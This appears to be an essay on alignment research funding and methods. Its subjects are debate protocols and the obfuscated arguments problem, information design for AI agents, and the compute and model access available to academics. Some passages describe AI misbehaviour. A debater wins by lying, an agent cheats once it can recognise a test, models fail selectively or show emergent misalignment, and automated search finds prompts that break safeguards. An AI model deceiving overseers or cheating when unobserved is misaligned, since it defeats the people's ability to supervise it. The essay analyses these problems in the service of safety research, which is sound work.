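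AlphaGo's developers ran into a version of this problem. Their program seemed superhuman when it played copies of itself, but a human beat it easily, so they fixed it and tried again. Irving doubts that alignment researchers will always get another try. If a mistake makes a model weak, its developers notice and lose some time, but if a mistake makes a very powerful model misaligned, they may lose control of it. He imagines a 20% chance of each kind of failure in every generation of models. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one alignment failure in five generations is about 67%.

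This argument shows that the experimental evidence has a gap, but it doesn't prove that theory can fill it. Irving himself lists three ways to study future systems, and two of them are experimental: working on the most advanced models available, and designing small experiments that reproduce an expected obstacle. The third is to write down a mathematical model of the future system.

Theorists can also rule out many methods at once. Suppose one line of a million-line program is dangerous, and a reviewer has time to read 1,000 lines. If nothing hints at where the dangerous line is, every way of choosing the 1,000 lines has a one-in-1,000 chance of including it, so researchers don't need to test different reviewers. Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when researchers are deciding which directions to pursue.

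Andrea Lincoln, one of the Alignment Project's advisers, says on UK AISI's website that provable guarantees suit problems where the solution has to withstand optimisation pressure, for instance from a system that searches hard for a high score. David Dalrymple made a similar argument for ARIA's programme when he compared proofs with tests.

### How a debate settles a million-step claim

A reviewer with a million lines to check needs someone to point to the line that matters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving that job to a second AI system. The two systems argue before a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

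Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,048,576 (2²⁰). A judge working alone would have to test more than a million numbers. The right answer is 82,025, but Alice says 82,026.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. She says 43,390 and 38,636, and the judge checks that they add up.
2. Bob knows that the upper half has only 38,635 primes, so he challenges that half.
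3. Alice divides her figure for the upper half in the same way, and Bob again picks a half that is wrong.
4. After 20 halvings one number is left. Alice's claim about it is false, and the judge tests that number and finds out.

Alice can't hide a wrong total, because at least one of its two parts must also be wrong. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no wrong half to challenge. The judge does 20 additions and tests a single number.

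Debaters can settle a dispute about a million-step computer program in the same way. Alice states the program's result after half the steps, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about only one step. This works only if each step has a single correct outcome that the judge can check, so debate can't settle how a coin landed if the judge can't see the coin.

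Complexity theorists can say how much the judge gains. They model the judge as a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The table shows which questions such a judge can settle with different kinds of help if everyone plays perfectly.

| Help for the judge | The answer to question q is yes if | Class of questions |
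| --- | --- | --- |
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One prover, who supplies evidence x | some x makes H accept | NP |
| Two debaters, one statement each | Alice has an x that makes H accept whatever y Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters, with a number of turns that grows polynomially | Alice can make H accept whatever Bob says at each turn | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a Go game with a limited number of turns. A single prover can't easily convince a judge of this, because the evidence would have to cover every reply the opponent might make, but two debaters can play the game instead. Theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

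The judge's time matters too, because human judges are expensive. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if debate can settle a question, the judge needs to look at only about log n places in the transcript, where n is the length of the question. The theorem gives a rate of growth, so the actual number could be some multiple of log n, but the judge's work increases very slowly as questions get longer.

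Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two programs, one honest and one lying, then each committed to an answer and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge picked the honest program's answer 88.9% of the time. This shows that a weak judge can do better when opponents choose the evidence, but neither program could lie about what a pixel looked like, while debaters who use language can lie about almost anything.

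### The flaw that neither debater can find

The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so Bob could always find the wrong half. Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, tested debate with people. As Irving told 80,000 Hours, her debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop them, but she couldn't find a rule to stop one of them, in which the dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that sounded right. Both debaters could suspect a mistake somewhere, but neither could find it, and the honest one couldn't persuade the judge without pointing to it.

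Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and prime numbers again provide an example. Let x be a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can run a fast test that shows x isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice then splits the numbers between 1 and the square root of x in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about one half, but to find out which, he would have to factor x. RSA encryption is secure only because nobody can do this quickly for such numbers.

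This debate differs from the counting example only in that Bob can't find the factor, whereas he could count the primes in each half. If he guesses, he will follow the flaw through all 20 halvings about once in a million debates. Training would then reward Alice for lying almost every time, even though both debaters know she is lying.

Irving says that other methods in which AI helps people supervise AI, including some that companies now use, could face the same obstacle. Before anyone trains a model with any new method, theorists can therefore ask whether an honest system can win without solving an impossibly hard problem.

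*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which an honest debater can win with limited computing power. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large change to a company's software, they would have to explain every part of the code, so debate would lose much of its advantage.

### What the 2025 reply assumes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now only states how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks the claim she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to his error, and they continue with that claim until a person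 can judge what is left.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob replies that exactly one of her ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He can therefore reject her overall claim while giving each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one interval to check, her claim about it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by ten percentage points and she earns little. If she divides that interval into ten again, his error falls to about one point. She could earn much more by showing that one of his estimates is badly wrong, but she would need to know where the factor is.

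Alice is also rewarded at the start for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the answer. If his estimates are good enough that she can't tell them from the truth, she does best on average by answering honestly.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions, the most restrictive of which is stability: small errors about the parts must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Let ε be the highest chance of error in any one part. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if

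chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. The expected number of wrong studies among them is at most 200ε, so the chance that 50 or more are wrong is at most 200ε/50, or 4ε. This argument has ρ = 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance of losing the majority. A proof with 200 essential steps has ρ = 200, so even a 0.5% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion worthless.

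If Alice's argument is unstable, she may lose even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules still prevent a dishonest prover from winning on average. They suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with machine-checked proofs and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The other assumptions are easier to state:

- When an honest Alice breaks up a claim, she must know the right answer to every part.
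- Training must lead Alice to a strategy that works even when Bob has learned his best reply to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.
- People must judge the final claims correctly.
- The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so individual answers can still be wrong. This is a serious limit if a model can choose when to fail.

The method could also require a lot of computation. Bob is supposed to need computing power comparable to Alice's, but the formula for his computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each round. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion. Training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to learn anything useful, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, this is about a million debates. If Bob had to guess among ten parts in every round, it would be 10 billion, so the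 new method is a large improvement but may still require too much computation.

The first version of the theorem was wrong because its definition of stability didn't support the proof. The corrected version, dated July 2026, credits co-authors Lijie Chen (UC Berkeley), Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun (both University of Texas at Austin) with finding and fixing the error. Theorists in a new field evidently make mistakes too, but other specialists can check their work without access to an AI model.

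Some of this transfers to AI as practical advice. Developers can give the two debaters different jobs and ask for explicit probabilities, then measure whether the judge's accuracy improves. They can't yet test the long debates the theory was designed for, because current models' accuracy, according to Irving, decays after a couple of turns. The theory also models the judge as a polynomial-time procedure, and people don't judge that way. The 2018 proposal described its complexity results as "analogies only".

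### Economics and an agent that forgets

Complexity theorists ask whether an honest strategy can win, while economists ask what rules would make an agent choose it. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris have an Alignment Project grant to apply two branches of economics, mechanism design and information design, to AI.

Mechanism designers choose the rules of a game so that people pursuing their own interests produce a good result. In one kind of auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a licence is worth £100 to a bidder, the best bid is £100. A lower bid could lose a profitable deal, and a higher one could win the licence at a price above £100. The seller learns what the licence is worth to the bidders without having to trust them.

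Information designers leave the rules alone and choose what each participant knows. Suppose an AI agent does ten tasks a day, and its operator secretly makes one of them a test. Cheating gains the agent 1 point on a real task and costs it 20 points on the test. If it can't tell them apart, its average result from cheating is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points,

so it does better to behave. If it can recognise the test, it gains by cheating on the other nine tasks.

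A human worker who finds out that the test has already happened can cheat safely for the rest of the day, but an operator can delete an AI agent's memory after every task so that it faces the same 10% risk each time. According to AISI, Bergemann and Morris will study this kind of "memory design" because it may offer ways to shape behaviour that don't exist when all the participants are human. They will also model how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences and what trade-offs this creates. Deleting all of an agent's memory would make it harder to corrupt but would also prevent it from learning what its user likes.

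The reasoning in these examples should apply to any system that responds consistently to rewards, and developers train models with rewards. It is less clear what would count as losing 20 points after training, when the model's parameters no longer change. The loss would influence only a model whose behaviour depends on later consequences for itself, such as being retrained. A model might also recognise tests by their style, and no rule about memory would prevent that.

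Economists also usually take people's preferences as given, whereas an AI developer partly creates the model's preferences. Training an agent to have no inclination to cheat may be easier than designing rules for an agent that has one. The rules are most useful as a backup in case the training fails without anyone noticing.

### Judges with human weaknesses

Debate reduces a million steps to one, but someone still has to judge that step correctly. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They collected possible remedies from psychology, such as choosing better judges and telling people to answer from knowledge instead of belief. The evidence was mixed. For example, some studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, while another found no effect.

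Psychologists can help by working out which errors judges share. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three have the same misconception, voting doesn't correct it. A dishonest debater can also steer the argument towards that misconception, so a mistake that judges rarely make in ordinary cases could decide most debates.

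AISI's awards announcement gives no details of a cognitive-science project, so DARPA's Explainable AI programme is a better documented example of publicly funded psychology. The programme found that people can like an explanation without understanding the system. The same should hold for debate, where a judge who feels convinced may not have understood the argument, so experimenters need to measure accuracy separately.

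Researchers can measure accuracy only if they know the right answer. In studies of debate, they can get around this by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, as Barnes did. The debaters then know more than the judge but don't necessarily reason better. An AI system that reasons better than any human might mislead people in ways that no human debater would think of, and a study with human debaters couldn't detect this.

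### The case for experiments

Nobody has proved anything comparable about the models that people use. Resolution acknowledges that guarantees exist for some algorithms that learn from rewards, but not for neural networks, and says it isn't trying to prove any for neural networks. It hopes to prove that training methods are safe under stated assumptions, then use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It says that its theories and proofs will be "toy", so they will always need experimental support.

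Irving replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that useful theories often leave out detail. Engineers can predict how a steel beam bends without modelling its atoms, and alignment theorists might be able to predict a model's behaviour without modelling every parameter. But engineers have tested their theory on many beams. Nobody can yet test a theory of superhuman AI on a superhuman system, so theorists could leave out something important without knowing it.

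Newcomers also risk solving the wrong problem. The history of debate supports this objection, because the 2018 theorem was correct but assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. When people debated physics questions, the results showed how much the limits of real debaters matter. A cryptographer or economist new to alignment could easily make a similarly convenient assumption and spend a two-year grant on it. Advice from people who work with models reduces this risk, though it could also steer newcomers towards the advisers' own interests.

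Most of the recent practical progress has also come from experiments. In work on "emergent misalignment", for instance, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to praise dictators. Others found that the effects of training on good behaviour can spread in a similar way. Irving considers this one of the most hopeful areas in alignment, and says nobody has yet built a solid theory of it. He also accepts that AI companies have good reason to trust experiments, which have worked for them so often.

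Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Import AI 461*. He thinks today's failures are roughly manageable because companies have learned to monitor models and fix the problems they find. He still wants better methods before AI systems begin to build their successors, and he welcomed Resolution's launch for that reason. This seems a fair division. Experiments are the better guide while developers can see and correct failures, and the case for theory depends on how soon developers lose that ability.

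### When AI systems do the research

By 2026, AI systems could do part of both the experimental and the theoretical work. Resolution says that coding agents have improved so much since late 2025 that automated experiments are now feasible, and that frontier models have begun to do mathematical research. For example, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

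Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. An AI system can attempt thousands of proofs and discard the failures without taking up anyone's time. Experiments are harder to check, because a clean result may come from a badly chosen test.

Experimenters benefit as well. Clark's newsletter describes a benchmark of 82 tasks that a research intern might do, such as noticing that a paper omits an important comparison or recognising that a line of work has reached a dead end. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 68.3%. Progress is also fast. On the hardest part of another benchmark, which checks whether code is good enough for a real project to accept, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, and Claude Fable reached about 30% before Clark had published his comments. Neither benchmark measures alignment experiments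 directly, but those experiments need the same skills. If AI makes the experiments much easier to run, researchers can test many ideas on real models without first needing a theory for choosing between them.

Automation doesn't answer the main objection to either experiments or theory. Automated experiments on today's models still only give evidence about today's models, however many are run. An AI system that proves theorems quickly can prove them about a badly chosen model of AI as quickly as about a good one, which makes the newcomer's mistake easier to repeat and perhaps harder to notice. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. A public funder hiring a mathematician therefore has more reason than before to value the ability to tell whether a theorem describes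 a real AI system over the ability to prove the hardest theorems.

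## Does scarce compute and model access push public grants towards theory?

Scarce compute and model access probably explain why public funders don't pay anyone to train a frontier model, but they don't explain why several funders chose theory. The hypothesis is that researchers on public grants can't afford to train the most capable models and rarely get access to their internals, so funders support work that requires neither. But many experiments also require neither. A university team can download a smaller model, retrain it and examine its parameters, sometimes for very little money.

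### OpenAI's case for leaving large experiments to companies

OpenAI made this argument most clearly when it funded the Alignment Project. It said that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do research that depends on "access to frontier models and significant compute", and that independent researchers often find such work difficult. It wanted teams outside the companies to explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas". It also wanted some of them to work on problems that would still matter if today's main methods stopped scaling, so that the field wouldn't depend on those methods alone.

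The argument that scarce compute favours theory rests on the economic idea of comparative advantage. Even if a company does everything better than a university, the university contributes most where it is least far behind. With £1 million, a university can buy only a tiny fraction of the compute behind a frontier model. At £150,000 a year with overheads, the same sum would employ a mathematician for nearly seven years. That mathematician may be as good as any the company could hire. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution told 80,000 Hours that the companies do hardly any alignment theory, so outside theorists are also unlikely to repeat the companies' work.

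OpenAI has an interest in this division because it leaves companies in charge of experiments on their own products. The division also treats model access as scarce in the same way as compute. Chips cost money whoever buys them, but a company that has already trained a model could let outsiders inspect it for a small fraction of the training cost. Companies have reasons to refuse, such as the risk of theft, but access is scarce partly because they choose to restrict it.

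OpenAI's reasons cannot explain AISI's choice of disciplines either. AISI published its call more than six months before OpenAI's announcement, which Business Today dates to 19 February 2026.

### What £1 million of compute can do

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI developers use, can do about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, which is roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum. If it rents for £2 an hour, a £1 million grant buys

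£1,000,000 ÷ £2 = 500,000 chip-hours,

500,000 × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ = 7 × 10²³ operations.

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At £2 an hour per chip, that training run would cost about £700 million.

The assumed price is now low. The price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and chips for hire without a contract had sold out. In October 2026 the company blog IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 at two smaller providers and $5.97 for capacity booked in advance from Amazon. At the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement, $2.35 to $5.97 is about £1.75 to £4.46. Grok 4 therefore needed between 600 and 1,600 times as much compute as a £1 million grant would buy.

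The next table applies the £2 price to larger budgets. It shows upper limits, because most of this money has to pay for people.

| Budget, if spent entirely on chips | Chip-hours | Operations | Grok 4 needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average Alignment Project grant (£450,000) | 225,000 | 3 × 10²³ | 1,600 times as many |
| Largest usual Alignment Project grant (£1 million) | 500,000 | 7 × 10²³ | 700 times as many |
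| The whole Alignment Project (£27 million) | 13.5 million | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 26 times as many |
| Resolution's full private grant (£119 million) | 60 million | 8 × 10²⁵ | 6 times as many |

So none of these funders could have trained Grok 4, even if it had given all its money to one team. But alignment researchers can learn a lot from smaller models. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured how long it takes to train well-known models on the hardware that universities own. The largest was the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open research models. They estimated that eight H100s could train it from scratch in 32 days. That is 6,144 chip-hours, or about £12,000, so a £1 million grant could pay for about 80 such runs.

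Researchers need to train a model more than once to find out what one part of training does. If a team suspects that models learn to threaten people from threats in their training text, it can train one model on all the text and another with the threats removed, then compare them. Training both at Pythia's size would cost about £25,000.

Khandelwal and colleagues describe a case where the lack of such comparisons misled researchers, who credited the success of CLIP, a 2021 image model, to its training objective. It took three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective contributed less than they had thought.

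Retraining an existing model is cheaper still. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). For a model with 70 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of new text, that comes to

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or 30 chip-hours, which cost £60. Real runs may cost several times as much, because short jobs use chips less efficiently, but a team could still afford hundreds of them.

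The grant money can't buy evidence about how the largest models behave. A safeguard that works on a model with seven billion parameters may fail on one a hundred times larger, much as TrojAI's detectors did worse as models grew. A public funder can reasonably worry about paying for 80 careful experiments whose results don't carry over to larger models. Theory has a similar problem, though, because a theorem about a simplified model of AI may not apply to frontier systems.

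### What university researchers have now

Most academics have far less compute than a £1 million grant would buy. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used for most AI work) for days at a time. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't link separate machines to work on one job. One professor at an American liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four gaming-class GPUs.

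The respondents mostly ran experiments anyway. Between 70% and 80% used their chips for jobs such as running models, retraining them or training small ones, and 57% analysed models. Only 17% trained language or vision models from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

Fifty survey respondents, mostly doctoral students, recruited through social media and academic message boards are weak evidence about a whole profession, but a larger study points the same way. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) analysed about 6,500 papers on large pre-trained models from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. Among accepted papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four. About 85% of the papers studied how to run or adapt an existing model, and only 13% studied the first, most expensive stage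 of training.

Scarcity has not driven academics out of experimental work on AI. Academics were the senior authors on about three-quarters of the papers that Hao and colleagues analysed. The study has two biases that make academic research seem to need less compute than it does. It mostly covers people who managed to publish, so it misses those who gave up for lack of chips. And when Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' accounts, 46% of the authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper indicated, often for experiments they left out.

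It is less clear whether more computing power leads to better research. Hao and colleagues found that papers that used more of it tended to attract more citations, but well-equipped institutions also have famous researchers and large networks, which may also attract citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of papers from leading conferences on language processing.

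### Public money for chips

Funders can reduce the shortage by giving researchers compute as well as cash. The Alignment Project, for example, offers cloud credits worth up to £5 million. The UK government said the credits would allow experiments "beyond typical academic reach", and Amazon's John Davies said researchers could use them to run control experiments and stress-test models. AISI decides case by case who gets the credits, and lists training and scaling among the permitted uses.

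If AISI split the credits equally among 60 projects, each would get about £83,000. That would rent nearly five chips for a year at £2 an hour per chip, or about two at the October price for Amazon's pre-booked capacity. This would usefully add to a university's own machines, but it wouldn't change what kind of research a team can do. If AISI gave the credits to only five projects, each could use £1 million of compute, as much as the largest usual grant.

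Britain also has the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers that researchers use without charge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that AIRR began with £250 million for two machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, and that the government has promised to make it twenty times larger by 2030. Computer Weekly's *Dawn supercomputer gets sixfold boost thanks to £36m funding injection* says that Dawn alone had supported 350 projects before the £36 million upgrade.

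Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists several routes by which UK researchers can apply for this compute. The entry route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. Spread evenly, these hours would keep between four and five GPUs running continuously, about as many as a typical academic can already use for short periods. UKRI intends this route partly for first-time users and for testing code before a larger application.

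The largest awards, from UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, are between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. At £2 an hour, the maximum is worth £2.8 million, nearly three times the largest usual grant from the Alignment Project. But UKRI reserves these awards for scientific priorities such as nuclear fusion, medical research and new materials. Alignment isn't one of them, although a team that uses AI to automate alignment research could perhaps apply under "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". UKRI provides no money with the compute, so the team would need another grant for salaries. The scheme also accepts only UK-based researchers, which excludes many of the Alignment Project's winners.

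The US equivalent is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Its pilot supported about 900 research and teaching teams in two and a half years (Allen and Taufer, 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*). In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. NSF's shared national computers are also free to use, but from 2014 to 2023 researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Researchers elsewhere may not know how to apply, or may lack the staff to help them.

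### Querying a model and opening it up

Compute doesn't help researchers who can't get access to the model they want to study. The Alignment Project is funding work at the ELLIS Institute on whether a model can tell that someone is testing it. The table uses this question to show what different kinds of access allow.

| Access | What a researcher can do | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Give the model tests and realistic tasks, then compare its answers | Anyone who pays |
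| Retraining through the company's service | Train the model on new examples and see whether it still behaves differently in tests | Customers of some companies |
| Open weights (downloadable parameters) | Look for internal activity that appears only during tests, suppress it and run the test again | Anyone with enough chips |
| Open weights and full training records | Find out which data or stage of training taught the model to recognise tests | Anyone, for a few research models such as Pythia |
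| Access by agreement with a developer | Test a frontier model before release, and sometimes inspect it more closely | The developer's staff and a few outsiders such as AISI |

An NSF workshop report, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), says that companies sell queries to their best models but don't release the models themselves, which limits the research that academics can do. Some academics gain more access by collaborating with a company or sending it interns. They can then use clusters with up to tens of thousands of GPUs, but they can't always publish the results.

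Open-weight models fill much of the gap in model access. Hao and colleagues found that papers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more often than any others. Irving gives an example from alignment. After other researchers discovered emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model behave badly elsewhere too, AISI chose open-weight models for similar work, although it had better access to closed models than almost any other outside body.

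Open models only partly replace frontier models, because they are usually less capable and the large ones need a lot of memory even to run. Four GPUs with 80 gigabytes each can hold at most 160 billion parameters at the usual two bytes per parameter, so the typical academic in the 2024 survey couldn't load the biggest open models without compressing them.

Access to the best closed models may also get worse. Resolution expects companies to keep some frontier models private for long periods and to deny access to independent groups with weak security. It says companies may sometimes not be free to decide alone who gets access. A small university group probably couldn't afford the security a company would demand, even if a public funder paid for all its compute.

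### Do funders with more compute pay for more experiments?

If scarcity pushes funders towards theory, those with more compute and better model access should support more experiments. DARPA's AI Forge fits, since it pays for compute separately and calls for work on actual models. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program seems to fit only partly. It offered no compute and mostly funded formal methods and control engineering, but its largest grants required experiments, which researchers could run on robots and small vehicles for much less than a frontier model costs.

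AISI's grants are the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Its Challenge Fund gave each project at most £200,000, yet asked mainly for tools and tests on current models. The Alignment Project offered larger grants and free compute, and its agenda included much more theory. If a shortage of resources were the main influence, the Challenge Fund should have the more theoretical agenda.

AISI may fund outsiders to do theory partly because it can't share its own model access with them. But its alignment team planned to do theory too, so the team evidently thought theory was worth doing even with that access.

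Some of the team went on to found Resolution, which is a similar case but privately funded. It plans to spend heavily on compute for AI systems that help with proofs and for small and medium-sized experiments, but with "no large training runs!" It is only a partial counterexample, because even its full grant would have bought only a sixth of the compute for Grok 4. But it could have paid for thousands of experiments at Pythia's size and made those its main work.

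Its founders also considered joining an AI company, which they say would have solved the problems of model access and security. They stayed independent because they wanted to be free to warn the public if alignment proves difficult, and because they thought safety teams inside companies get drawn into too narrow a range of research, most of it purely empirical. They therefore gave up access they could probably have had, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

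Half a dozen funders are too few to measure the effect of scarce compute, since they also differ in aims, staff and rules. A funder that is short of compute has a reason to choose research that needs little of it, but that includes experiments on open models, psychological studies of human judges and tests on small robots as well as theory. Scarcity can't explain why ARIA chose category theorists, few of whom would have trained large models even with enough compute.

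### Experiments that companies will run anyway

A funder may also avoid an experiment because it expects a company to run it. This is easy to confuse with lacking the means to run it, because in both cases the public money goes elsewhere. If given a computer large enough to train frontier models, a funder that had only lacked the means would start running the experiments, while one that expected companies to run them would still prefer to fund something else.

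ARIA's cancellation of its £18 million machine-learning award supports the view that funders leave to companies what companies will do anyway. It offers little support for the view that funders can't afford experiments. ARIA already knew in 2024 that £18 million was small beside AI companies' budgets, but by late 2025 it had changed its forecast of what those companies would soon build anyway. David Dalrymple didn't mention compute when he explained the decision in ARIA's interview. He planned to release the programme's mathematical tools openly so that AI companies could use them to train their next models.

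The two reasons also lead to different advice. If grantees only lack the means, the government can help by expanding AIRR and opening its largest awards to alignment research. If companies are going to do the work anyway, research on more public chips would mainly duplicate theirs, and funders should look for questions that companies neglect, whether those need theory or experiments. DARPA used the second argument to justify AI Forge.

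Leaving the work to companies is risky for a public funder, because a company can withhold unwelcome results. Companies also miss things. Owain Evans and others outside the large AI companies published the first major paper on emergent misalignment, based on retraining existing models, which is cheap. Anthropic and OpenAI then published related work, so this small experiment helped set the direction of research inside the companies.

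## Do mandates to build national research capacity widen the choice of disciplines?

A mandate to build national research capacity gives public funders a reason to recruit from fields outside alignment research, but it doesn't determine which fields. Canada funded AI safety research under several sets of rules and got a different mix of disciplines each time, although its universities stayed the same. The Alignment Project accepted applicants from any country and still had one of the broadest ranges of disciplines, so that range can't come mainly from a wish to strengthen British universities.

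### How the mechanism would work

Suppose a country has 10 alignment specialists and 1,000 mathematicians, engineers and social scientists whose skills might be useful for alignment. Its research ministry can fund 20 grants, all of which must go to researchers in the country.

1. If the ministry writes a call for specialists, at most 10 people apply and half the money stays unspent.
2. The ministry rewrites the call, with questions that mathematicians and social scientists recognise as theirs. If 5% of them apply, it has 60 bids and can pick the best third.
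3. Each winner hires two postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a doctorate), so the grants train 40 people.
4. If half of those people stay in the country and in the field, the ministry has 20 new specialists, and its next call will attract stronger bids.

A philanthropist with the same budget could skip most of this by funding specialists abroad.

Some government funders do have a duty to build national research capacity. NSF's legal mission includes "to promote the progress of science" and "to advance the national health, prosperity, and welfare", and its reviewers can credit proposals for contributing to a "globally competitive STEM workforce" (in science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department, expects the safety research it funds to contribute to "the development and retention of highly-qualified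 personnel".

A mandate to build national research capacity doesn't require a funder to look beyond the fields it already supports, because the funder can build capacity by strengthening a field that is already strong. NSF wanted its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program to create a community of researchers, and encouraged students and postdocs on funded projects to attend the program's annual meetings. It still gave most of the awards to control engineers and formal-methods researchers, who were already numerous at American universities.

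### Canada's programme

The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It gave C$27 million of this to CIFAR for research, under an agreement that runs until March 2029. CIFAR had been the government's partner for its national AI strategy since 2017. Under that strategy, CIFAR appoints Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, who are established AI researchers and mostly work with three national institutes: Mila in Montréal, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

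From the start, CIFAR said the programme would "build capacity and a community of researchers" across Canada. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's co-directors planned to begin with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could one day threaten humanity's survival. This choice allowed the programme to include subjects such as misinformation, which had more people working on it in Canada than loss of control did.

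CIFAR had announced 24 projects by the end of March 2026. The table sorts them by the main method in each public summary, so some placements are debatable.

| Awards | Projects | Funding for each | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalyst Grants, June 2025 | 10 | $100,000 for one year | Empirical machine learning 7; formal methods and control 2; cognitive science, social science and law 1 |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | $700,000 over two years | Empirical machine learning 2 |
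| Canadian awards in the Alignment Project, February 2026 | 4 | $165,000 for one year, perhaps a second | Learning theory and statistics 3; economics and game theory 1 |
| Sociotechnical Catalyst Projects, March 2026 | 8 | Up to $140,000 over two years | Cognitive science, social science and law 5; economics and game theory 2; empirical machine learning 1 |

About 11 of the 24 projects are sociotechnical: the eight in the last row, both Solution Networks, and a study of how software engineers keep control of AI coding tools. These projects account for roughly 60% of the money because the two networks are so large. Perhaps ten of the 24 are strictly alignment research. Many of the others deal with misinformation or political persuasion.

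The awards total about $4.2 million if the Alignment Project grants last one year and the sociotechnical projects receive the maximum. That is about 15% of CIFAR's $27 million, with nearly a third of the agreement's term elapsed. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) also mentions work at the three institutes, and CIFAR may have spent other money on it. Even so, most of the budget was probably still available in spring 2026, and later awards could change the balance.

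### Different rules, different disciplines

CIFAR's first ten grants went mostly to people who already worked on AI. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists a Canada CIFAR AI Chair on every team. Gauthier Gidel of Mila, for instance, is looking for a more efficient automated way to find prompts that break a language model's safeguards. Gillian Hadfield of the Vector Institute draws on economics, political science and research on how cultures evolve, but she tests the ideas by training AI agents to debate. Each grant could support up to two postdocs, and the minister responsible, Evan Solomon, described the round as an investment in "homegrown talent".

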